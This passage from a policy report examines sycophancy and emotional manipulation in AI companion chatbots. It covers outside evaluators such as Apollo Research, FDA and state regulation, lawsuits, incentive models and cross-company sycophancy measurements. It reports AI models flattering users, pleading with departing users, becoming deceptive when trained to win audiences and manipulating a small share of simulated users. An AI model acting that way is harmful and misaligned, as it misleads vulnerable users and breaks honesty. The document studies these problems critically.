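Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, negotiated similar rights. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The terms also prevent Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm.

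Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce also says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR has about 35 employees and discloses that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues is worth a lot of money. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time.

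Gyges wrote before METR published its report, which weakens part of his case because METR told readers plainly how much evidence Anthropic had removed. His point about Anthropic ending the arrangement still stands, and it applies at least as strongly to a well-being council, since few users would notice if a company stopped holding the council's meetings.

The assessors mainly examine loss of control over AI, internal safeguards and the pace of AI research. Transluce's review of manipulation tests comes closest to emotional AI, but its announcement does not mention companionship or emotional reliance. A company could still use the same kind of contract to cover those subjects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate disagreements. The maker of a companion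 app could adopt all three, though a small company might reasonably start with one report a year.

### Do advisers improve products or just lend their names?

Defenders of company councils can argue that private advice helps companies fix problems before they reach users. An engineer may admit to a trusted psychiatrist that a feature is making people anxious, but is unlikely to tell someone who might publish it. If every clinician with doubts refused to help, companies would make the same decisions with less expertise.

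The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's October 2025 update, which clinicians helped prepare and which produced fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. The results don't separate the clinicians' contribution from other improvements to the model, but they probably contributed something. However, these clinicians worked directly on ChatGPT's replies rather than meeting as a council to discuss them.

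Critics see councils mainly as publicity. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused OpenAI of "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety". It argued that a safe chatbot would have to be less engaging and less sycophantic, and therefore less profitable. The accusation is too sweeping, because OpenAI had by then begun testing for emotional reliance. But the advice that matters most is the kind the article describes, which would make a chatbot safer but reduce profit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even the work of assessors with good access "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

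Clinical advisers may influence some of a company's decisions and not others. OpenAI took advice on how to word a message to parents, but it told its council that it would go ahead with erotica despite the council's unanimous opposition. It had also released the flattering GPT-4o update despite the misgivings of its own expert testers, so working inside the company doesn't guarantee influence.

Counting how often a company follows its clinical advisers' recommendations doesn't show how much influence they have. Suppose a council makes 20 recommendations and the company adopts 18. If the two it rejected were the only ones that would have reduced use or revenue, the company rejected its advisers' recommendations whenever they conflicted with its commercial interests. It may also have already planned to do some of the 18 it adopted.

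A useful record would include what the company planned before each meeting, the question it asked, the data it shared, the advice it received (including any dissent), and what it did next and why. It would also list major launches that the council never saw, because a company could otherwise get a perfect record by asking only easy questions. It would also cover what happened to users, such as whether signs of dependence became less common. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, asks the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about catastrophic risks, but the same standard suits a well-being council.

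Companies will object that such a record would reveal their plans to competitors. They could publish it six months late, or give the full version to a board committee and a redacted one to the public, as Transluce will do. OpenAI could easily start with adult mode, which has been on hold since March. Publishing the council's January advice and its own reasons for stopping would reveal little that a competitor could use.

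## How much do law and self-regulation leave to the companies?

Clinical advisers can object to a product, but only a government can force a company to change or withdraw it. In the United States, most emotional AI reaches the public without official review. The main exception is for medical devices, and a company can often decide whether its product counts as one by choosing what to claim about it.

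### Wellness product or medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) applies this definition to psychiatric conditions. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition if it is for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's current guidance on that exclusion, *General Wellness* (2026), includes promoting relaxation and managing stress among its examples of acceptable claims, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026).

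The claims in this table are invented, and all four could describe the same chatbot.

| Claim | Likely status | Who judges its safety before launch |
|---|---|---|
| "Unwind and manage everyday stress" | Wellness product | The company |
| "Feel less anxious" | Unclear, since anxiety is both a feeling and a diagnosis | The company, unless the FDA objects |
| "Treats generalised anxiety disorder" | Medical device | The FDA |
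| "Ask me anything" | General assistant with no health claim | The company |

A wellness company doesn't have to send the FDA any evidence. It is still barred from deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects companies to have sound scientific evidence for health claims. But the FTC normally looks at a claim only after the public has seen it, whereas a device maker generally has to satisfy the FDA before it starts selling. For a new kind of treatment, that usually means running clinical trials, and the FDA can also require the maker to keep monitoring the product once it is on sale.

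This arrangement can put a company with good evidence at a disadvantage. The independent trial in Mexico found that the Mindsurf app reduced depression. A company that advertised such a result to Americans would probably be making a device claim, while a competitor with no trial could keep promising calm. Flourish Science's press-release claim about depression and anxiety came close to being a device claim, though one sentence doesn't determine what a product is for.

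### What the FDA has done so far

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices without AI. The agency acknowledged in a briefing paper that most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products it has not reviewed.

According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app company, the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices by September 2026 but still included no generative-AI product for a mental-health condition. The FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription product for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July 2026, but it is not a chatbot.

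In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about several hypothetical therapy chatbots. The committee hesitated to recommend one for people at higher risk without a clinician's supervision, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. When FDA staff described a chatbot that doctors could prescribe to depressed children, the members sat in silence. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," according to the legal news service Law360.

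Bhatt opened the meeting by saying it would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That left out ChatGPT and other general assistants.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Under the paper's approach, the FDA would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that treated suicidal patients without a clinician would presumably rate high on both, but the FDA might never rate the same chatbot if its maker sold it as a friend to talk to. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the general approach but doesn't want it to cover software that falls outside the legal definition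 of a device.

The FDA received hundreds of comments on the discussion paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), but the paper is not binding. Meanwhile, the agency has begun a pilot that lets some generative-AI devices reach patients before their makers have proved them safe, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). Early use could produce better evidence than a small trial, but patients would be relying heavily on the maker's own judgement during that period.

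### What the state laws fix and what they leave open

States have moved faster than the federal government. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least eight other laws deal with chatbots that offer mental-health care or claim to.

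The table covers the main laws and two others that show how the approach has changed. "Operator" means the company that makes the chatbot available.

| Law | What it fixes | What it leaves to the operator | Flattery or engagement tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (in force) | AI disclosure, crisis referral, break reminders for known minors | The rest of the crisis protocol | Not covered |
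| New York's 2025 law (in force) | AI reminders every three hours, crisis referral | The rest of the crisis protocol | Not covered |
| Illinois's 2025 therapy law (in force) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | Products not presented as therapy | Not covered |
| Oregon SB 1546 (from 2027) | Crisis contacts, break reminders for minors | How to help someone who stays at risk after a referral | Rewards and guilt, for minors |
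| Washington HB 2225 (from 2027) | AI reminders every three hours, hourly for minors | "Reasonable" ways to detect risk | Praise, guilt and pressure to return or pay, for minors |
| California's Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Default limits on children's time, memory and notifications | The risk assessment and "reasonable measures" against harmful replies | Flattery and reliance, for minors |
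| New York's 2026 law (from 2027) | Bans twelve features for minors | The safety guardrails that engagement may not override | Flattery, sycophancy and some engagement tactics, for minors |

The Illinois law restricts AI therapy, but its reach depends on the word "therapy", much as the reach of FDA review depends on the word "treat". Licensed professionals may use AI only to support their work, yet a company can still publish self-help material that it does not present as therapy. Utah's law leaves even more to the company, which gains a legal defence if it writes, follows and files its own safety policy.

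California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The protocol has to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but the operator writes the rest. The law also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts without naming any.

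From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a company that reports 50,000 referrals may have more users in distress than one that reports 5,000, a better detector, or a detector that raises more false alarms. The law doesn't require operators to estimate how many people at risk they missed.

An earlier draft of SB 243 went much further. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, sycophancy was a chief concern, and the bill would have required reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for maximising engagement. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, describes regular independent third-party audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use. Later amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result, according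 to the California Legislature.

The final law omits the audits and the limits on engagement, the two provisions that bore most directly on the companies' conflict of interest. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed industry pressure and called the result "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids*). That is too harsh, since a crisis referral could save a life and people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

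### The new rules on flattery and engagement

The second round of laws covers much of what the first left out. Oregon's law prohibits companion chatbots from simulating distress or loneliness, or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a minor tries to leave. Washington's adds bans on pressure to return often and on framing purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the clauses side by side.

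These rules would cover much of the pleading found in the audit of companion apps' goodbyes. Oregon's rules probably don't cover the "one more thing" hook, which relies on curiosity rather than guilt. Washington's might cover it, because they also ban statements designed to discourage breaks.

Washington's rule on praise applies to excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". A company whose chatbot became sycophantic as a side effect of training could argue that it never designed the praise for that purpose.

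Oregon defines a companion chatbot narrowly, as a system that remembers users, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustains a personal dialogue. A company might escape the law by removing the unprompted questions. California's definition covers any chatbot capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, so it probably includes some general assistants, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

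Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Operators must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child may chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, which leave the company little to interpret.

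Much of the rest leaves room for the companies to decide. The full text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or from using praise "disproportionate to the context". The operator also assesses its own product's risks before launch, using methods it chooses but must describe. It must consider severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", which might let it overlook the few unusually vulnerable children. The experiment in which a model learned to manipulate only 2% of simulated users shows why that could matter.

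Outside audits begin in 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Sacra estimated Character.AI's revenue at about $30 million a year, so a companion app of that size could operate under the law for five years before its first outside audit. The exemption saves start-ups a large expense, but it also covers many of the companies that depend most on users' emotional attachment.

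The operator hires and pays the auditor. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* summarises the law as including audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General". But under the law's text, the operator writes the summary that goes to the attorney general, who can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. An earlier draft had the auditor send the report directly. The penalties are more substantial, at up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so a single violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

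New York's second law, signed in October, has the strongest wording on sycophancy. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans "flattery or sycophancy" even when it is neither excessive nor deliberate. The ban applies to every user until the operator has checked that the user is an adult, and fines can reach $25,000 per violation. Steyer, who had dismissed SB 243, called this law the strongest of its kind in the country.

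New York's law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected that companies can't tell in advance whether they comply, and that the restrictions could eliminate tutoring programs that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. The attorney general can issue rules, which could supply definitions.

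Suppose the man whose sister forgot his birthday were sixteen. California's rule might cover a reply that praised his "real strength" in cutting her off, but it probably wouldn't cover a calm reply agreeing that she had never cared about him. New York's rule could cover both. It could also lead a cautious company to stop its AI from agreeing with teenagers who are right.

The New York clause on engagement bans replies that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's "safety guardrails". The company builds those guardrails, so the clause restricts it less if it builds few of them.

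Both states' limits on memory may reduce sycophancy more than their rules on flattery, since models that have a profile of the user tend to agree inappropriately more often. But New York bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about their mental health more than twelve hours earlier, so it might have to ignore a girl's mention of suicide from the day before. California avoids this problem by exempting information necessary for a child's safety.

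None of these four laws had taken effect by early December 2026, and their rules on flattery and engagement protect only minors. Gluck expects some of Oregon's restrictions to raise free-speech questions, so courts may narrow them.

### What Congress has done

Congress has considered several chatbot bills but has not enacted a general safety duty. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. The House has passed a children's online safety package that covers chatbots, and Spring Health's deputy general counsel welcomed it. But at the end of November no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harms to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January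 will lapse.

Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. A federal law could raise the minimum standard in every state, but it could also override stricter state rules, depending on how Congress writes it.

### What have voluntary promises achieved?

OpenAI made one of the earliest attempts at self-regulation when it banned adult content in 2021, four years before California passed SB 243. Replika had been an early customer for OpenAI's GPT-3 model. After the two companies parted ways, Replika carried on with other models, which shows how little one supplier can do alone.

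A company can drop a rule that the law doesn't require at any time. No law required OpenAI to ban adult content, to plan its return as "adult mode" or to put that plan on hold.

Character.AI made a larger concession in late 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats with its characters. This reduced use among some of its keenest customers, which is evidence that companies sometimes put safety before engagement. But the company was also facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would have done without that legal pressure.

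Outside groups have checked some of the companies' promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments covered AI in general, so the finding is only rough evidence about AI companionship. In October 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had presented as having stronger safeguards, and rated it an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

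Wellness companies have published fewer promises that an outsider could test in this way. A pledge to "put well-being first" is compatible with almost any product. If a company instead promised that its chatbot would never ask a departing user to stay, outsiders could easily check by repeating the goodbye audit.

### Investigations, fines and lawsuits

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry that ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Few outsiders have seen answers to those questions, and the public may not see these in full because the FTC generally can't publish a company's confidential business information. The inquiry also need not lead to a penalty. The FTC began a study of social media and video companies in 2020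 and took almost four years to publish its report.

Italy used privacy law against the companion app Replika. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' personal data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no working age checks. The fine shows that existing law can be applied to companion apps, but the authority did not have to decide whether Replika's replies were good for users.

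In the United States, families have done much of the enforcement by suing companies. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over harm to minors in January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. One concerned a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. Settlements can compensate families and deter other companies, but they end cases without a court ruling on what a safe design would have been.

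Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of its staff. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims may recover only part of what it owes them. Large penalties may therefore do little to deter a small company that expects either to grow quickly or to fail.

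That month eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. The courts have not yet ruled on the claims.

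These suits bear directly on the conflict of interest because they seek to hold companies liable for what they say about the safety of their own products. If the states win, companies will have a strong reason to test before they make claims. They could also make fewer claims and change nothing else, since a company that never calls its chatbot safe is harder to accuse of deception.

### A duty of care or specific safeguards?

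Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care. The companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that companies have strong incentives to increase engagement, citing leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A general duty could cover a tactic that legislators hadn't thought of, such as the "one more thing" hook, without a new bill.

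The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, prefers narrower rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violence show a clear need for effective regulation. The paper's recommendations include rules for conversations about suicide, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, better parental controls and industry best practices. Ambrose also advises policymakers, among other things, not to set time limits or "scapegoat sycophancy".

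ITIF's best argument against a broad duty is that "harm" can be too vague to guide a company. A developer can test whether its chatbot gives a crisis number, but it can't easily predict whether a jury will decide three years later that the chatbot was too sympathetic to a lonely fifteen-year-old. The safest choice for the company might be to refuse all emotional conversations with teenagers, including those who have nobody else to talk to. Americans for Responsible Innovation could reply that other industries face the same uncertainty, and that required tests and published results would show companies much of what regulators expect before anyone gets hurt.

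Companies that write industry standards have an interest in what those standards leave out, which is a reason not to rely on them. The crisis-referral rules that ITIF supports cost a company little, while the limits on sycophancy and time that it opposes could reduce use. Parental controls protect only children whose parents use them. ITIF could fairly answer that a narrow rule officials enforce is worth more than a broad one courts strike down, and that a mistaken definition of sycophancy could make chatbots worse.

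An earlier draft of California's Adam's Law would have given operators a general duty to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers reduced obligations the groups considered prescriptive and burdensome, according to the California State Assembly. The final law lists specific safeguards and imposes no general duty. Families can still sue over violations, but only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

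A duty of care would also leave companies some say in what counts as safe. American courts often consider industry practice when deciding what was reasonable, though they don't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not giving them working radios, even though most tugboat owners didn't provide them. If a chatbot company defended itself with a good score on a benchmark it had helped write, the court would have to decide how much weight to give that score.

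## Do commercial incentives predictably weaken resistance to sycophancy?

Lawsuits and fines give companies a financial reason to make chatbots less sycophantic, but many critics think companies have stronger financial reasons to keep them sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues argue in *Science* that companies have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it and it drives engagement.

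If commercial incentives predictably weaken resistance to sycophancy, then companies that earn more from engagement should release more sycophantic models, other things equal, and competition should push companies that reduce sycophancy to undo the change. The claim would be false if sycophancy were unrelated to how companies earn money, or if fixes lasted while competition grew. Comparisons between companies need to account for differences in skill, since a small company might release a flattering chatbot only because it can't train a better one.

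### When does sycophancy pay?

Suppose a company is deciding whether to make its chatbot more agreeable. The change would bring in some extra revenue per user each month (g). It would also raise the share of users who leave each month (c), and each departure would cost the company the profit it expected from that customer (V). Finally, it would raise the monthly chance per user of a lawsuit or fine (p), which would cost L. The change pays when:

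g > cV + pL

In an example with invented numbers, the agreeable version of an emotional AI earns an extra $0.50 per user each month. It also drives away an extra 0.3% of users each month, each worth $60, which costs $0.18 per user. It leads to one extra lawsuit a month for every 50 million users, at $5 million per lawsuit, which costs another $0.10 per user. The company still gains $0.22 per user each month.

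If liability rises tenfold, from $0.10 to $1.00, the company loses $0.68 per user each month. The change stops being profitable once liability passes $0.32, just over three times its starting level. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If it has only $2 million, a $5 million lawsuit costs it at most $2 million, which lowers the starting liability term from $0.10 to $0.04. Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests this limit may matter for companion apps.

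The value of g depends on how the company earns money. If it relies on advertising or in-app purchases, longer chats raise g. With a flat subscription, g is about zero or slightly negative, so sycophancy pays only if it keeps people subscribed. In that case, c is negative and the churn term becomes a gain. Under this formula, tactics like the "one more thing" hook, which raised use without raising people's intention to quit, should last longest.

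Companies can also choose how sycophantic to make their AI. If a first increase in sycophancy earned $0.50, a second earned only $0.15, and each cost $0.28, a company would stop after the first. Even a company that cared only about profit might therefore settle at some level of sycophancy instead of raising it every year.

### What economic theory adds

In the payoff model, the company gains when its chatbot agrees with people. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that sycophancy can benefit the company even without that gain. (Neither economist worked on the *Science* paper.) In their model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is on some topics, and a user asks about a different one. She doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is on that topic, and the company wants her to think it is as reliable as on the advertised ones.

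Suppose a user believes that a breathing exercise will cut her panic attacks by 50%, while the evidence the chatbot finds points to 10%. A chatbot that is unsure of its evidence should answer somewhere between the two figures. If it gives the evidence half the weight, its honest answer is 30%. A chatbot as reliable as advertised might give the evidence three quarters of the weight and answer 20%. An answer further from the user's belief therefore makes the chatbot look more reliable, which gives the company a reason to push the answer below 30%.

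That is the opposite of sycophancy, but the result changes if she looks up only the answers that surprise her. Checks hurt a less reliable chatbot, and bold answers now lead to more checks. When the difference in checking between surprising and unsurprising answers is large enough, the company does best if some answers, such as 35%, are closer to her belief than the evidence warrants.

If Cheng and Reshidi are right, a company that sells reliability to subscribers can also have a reason for sycophancy, which would make any link between sycophancy and engagement revenue less clear. But their theorem covers questions with checkable answers, so it may not apply to questions such as whether a sister meant anything by forgetting a birthday.

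Competition could push companies in either direction. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that language models trained to win over simulated audiences became more deceptive, even when instructed to stay truthful. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) modelled the choice between advertising and subscriptions. In its model, rivals push a company towards answers without advertisements, because annoyed users can switch. Both results make sense if competition mainly gives users' existing tastes more influence over companies. A company with rivals loses users more easily when it does things they dislike or withholds things they like.

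*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) sets out conditions under which several flawed providers can together serve a user as well as one ideal provider. Roughly, some weighted average of the companies' goals has to match the user's. For example, if each drug company's model favours its own drug, a doctor who consults them all can cancel out the biases. Flattery is harder to cancel out, because if every company gains from a little of it, no average of their goals will suit a user who wants none. The user also has to consult several chatbots, which someone who is upset at midnight probably won't do.

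### OpenAI after the reversal

OpenAI's decisions after it withdrew its flattering April 2025 update are the best-documented case of a sycophancy fix under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, the new default model it released that August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking.

Outside tests found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it was better at detecting mental-health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT lab found it much better in simulated crises, but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises another comparison, in which researchers held simulated 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT and rated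 its sycophancy on a scale that goes up to 3. The average fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

Some users said the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the reasons people gave for wanting to keep GPT-4o. The largest group, 23% of the reasons, concerned trust and the continuity of a relationship. Another 18% concerned users' rights and the legitimacy of OpenAI's decision. A company that looks only at complaints and return visits will struggle to distinguish users who miss a familiar companion from users who miss flattery.

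In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI was planning an adult mode. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

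The memo is strong evidence that commercial incentives create pressure, because in it the head of the product told the whole company that its safer chatbot was a commercial problem and set a target for increasing use. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI then made ChatGPT more sycophantic, because a company can also attract daily users with faster answers or better search, and OpenAI updated ChatGPT that October to recognise distress more reliably.

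The personality options are a reasonable compromise, since they let people choose warmth without imposing it on everyone. They also lower the commercial cost of sycophancy, because someone who finds it irritating can choose "candid" instead of leaving. But the people who choose "friendly" may include those whom agreement is most likely to harm. Raphaël Raux, a researcher at MIT, told LaMontagne in *AI Sycophancy* that AI companies' "million-dollar question" is how to personalise a chatbot to each user, and that developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy.

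### What users punish and what they reward

The backlash of April 2025 shows that flattery can annoy customers, but the same people may also enjoy it. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, admits that ChatGPT's praise for her outline felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever call her ideas second-rate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that a company trying to train flattery out of a model might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". A public backlash could similarly teach companies to avoid only the flattery that users notice.

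*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that some users who noticed sycophancy stopped talking to AI about emotional matters but kept using it for practical tasks. A general assistant would lose fairly little revenue from this if those users kept paying, while a companion app would lose them as customers.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured demand more directly. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then discussed most of the decisions with a chatbot for about three minutes. In the ordinary version, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% in a version instructed to be more supportive.

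Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though chance could explain that difference. These effects are tiny, but we would expect the opposite if users always rewarded more flattery. The choice of model mattered more, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the newer GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

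By contrast, when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between styles of reply, a majority preferred the sycophantic one. The two results are compatible if people like some sycophancy but don't want more and more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a neutral chatbot as an alternative, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with a higher level. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. The topic probably matters too, since none of their tasks involved loneliness or a family quarrel.

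Buyers who need accuracy give companies a reason to reduce sycophancy. A business that uses an assistant to check contracts can lose money if the assistant agrees with a mistaken reading. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that more sycophantic replies tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.40, though the same automated judge scored both. But this incentive may do little for people who use chatbots for emotional support, because a company can sell a candid model to businesses and a warmer one to the public.

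A company's mix of customers, like its prices, may affect how its chatbot treats everyone. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on the emotional reactions of simulated users. The models endorsed people about as much as before when none of those users wanted validation, but became more approving in general when many did. In the training conversations, endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 0.71 to 0.92 out of 1. The models could not easily reserve approval for users who sought it, because an opening message revealed little about what a user wanted.

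### Are companies that depend on engagement more sycophantic?

Klem and Peters came closest to holding other things equal. They gave the same quarrels from Reddit to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both the website that ordinary users see and the programming interface that developers pay to use. They counted several kinds of sycophancy, such as softening deserved criticism or taking the user's side whichever party was asking.

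The consumer version was more sycophantic for ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%), but less so for DeepSeek (60.5% against 68.3%). Differences in companies' skill or model size are unlikely to explain these gaps, because each comparison is between two versions of the same company's model. Consumer apps add instructions and other features that may favour warmth, but Klem and Peters can't tell which ones matter. Some of the replies they counted as sycophantic may also have been merely kind.

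Their study doesn't isolate the effect of revenue either, since companies charge for both kinds of access. ChatGPT shows advertising on its cheaper plans, while Anthropic sells Claude mainly through subscriptions and usage fees. Yet the gap between the two versions was about 18 points for both ChatGPT and Claude.

Two other comparisons cover different behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models from six companies against a design code that forbids flattery, deference, posing as a human and hooks that prolong a conversation. It used real ChatGPT users' messages, or rewritten versions of them, that tend to provoke such behaviour. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user insist on a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns and recorded how often the model gave in.

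The table uses the newest model for which Huang and colleagues report a result. The columns cover different models from each company, and lower figures are better.

| Company | Main income from its chatbot or models | Broke the design code (Huang and colleagues) | Gave in to a false belief (Tang and colleagues) | Sycophancy in the consumer version (Klem and Peters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, usage fees, advertising | Between 13.8% and 27.2% | 65% | 81.6% |
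| Anthropic | Subscriptions, usage fees | 28.6% | 74% | 63.8% |
| Google | Subscriptions, usage fees, advertising in AI search | No steady trend | 97% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | Usage fees; models free to download | About 60% | 92% | 60.5% |
| xAI | Subscriptions, usage fees | 13.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The results show no clear order by revenue model. Of the four companies with results in both of the last two columns, OpenAI did best at resisting a stubborn user and worst in the consumer test, while Google did the reverse.

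xAI is an awkward case for the claim. It offers a flirtatious companion character in its Grok app, as Knox and colleagues note, so it has an obvious interest in users' attachment. Yet within 19 months its models went from the highest rate of violations in the *EUDAIMONIA* test (67.3%) to the lowest (13.8%). That result covers the underlying model, however, and the companion character may behave very differently. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models are awkward in the opposite way. They stayed near 60%, although their makers earn nothing from conversations on copies that other people download and run.

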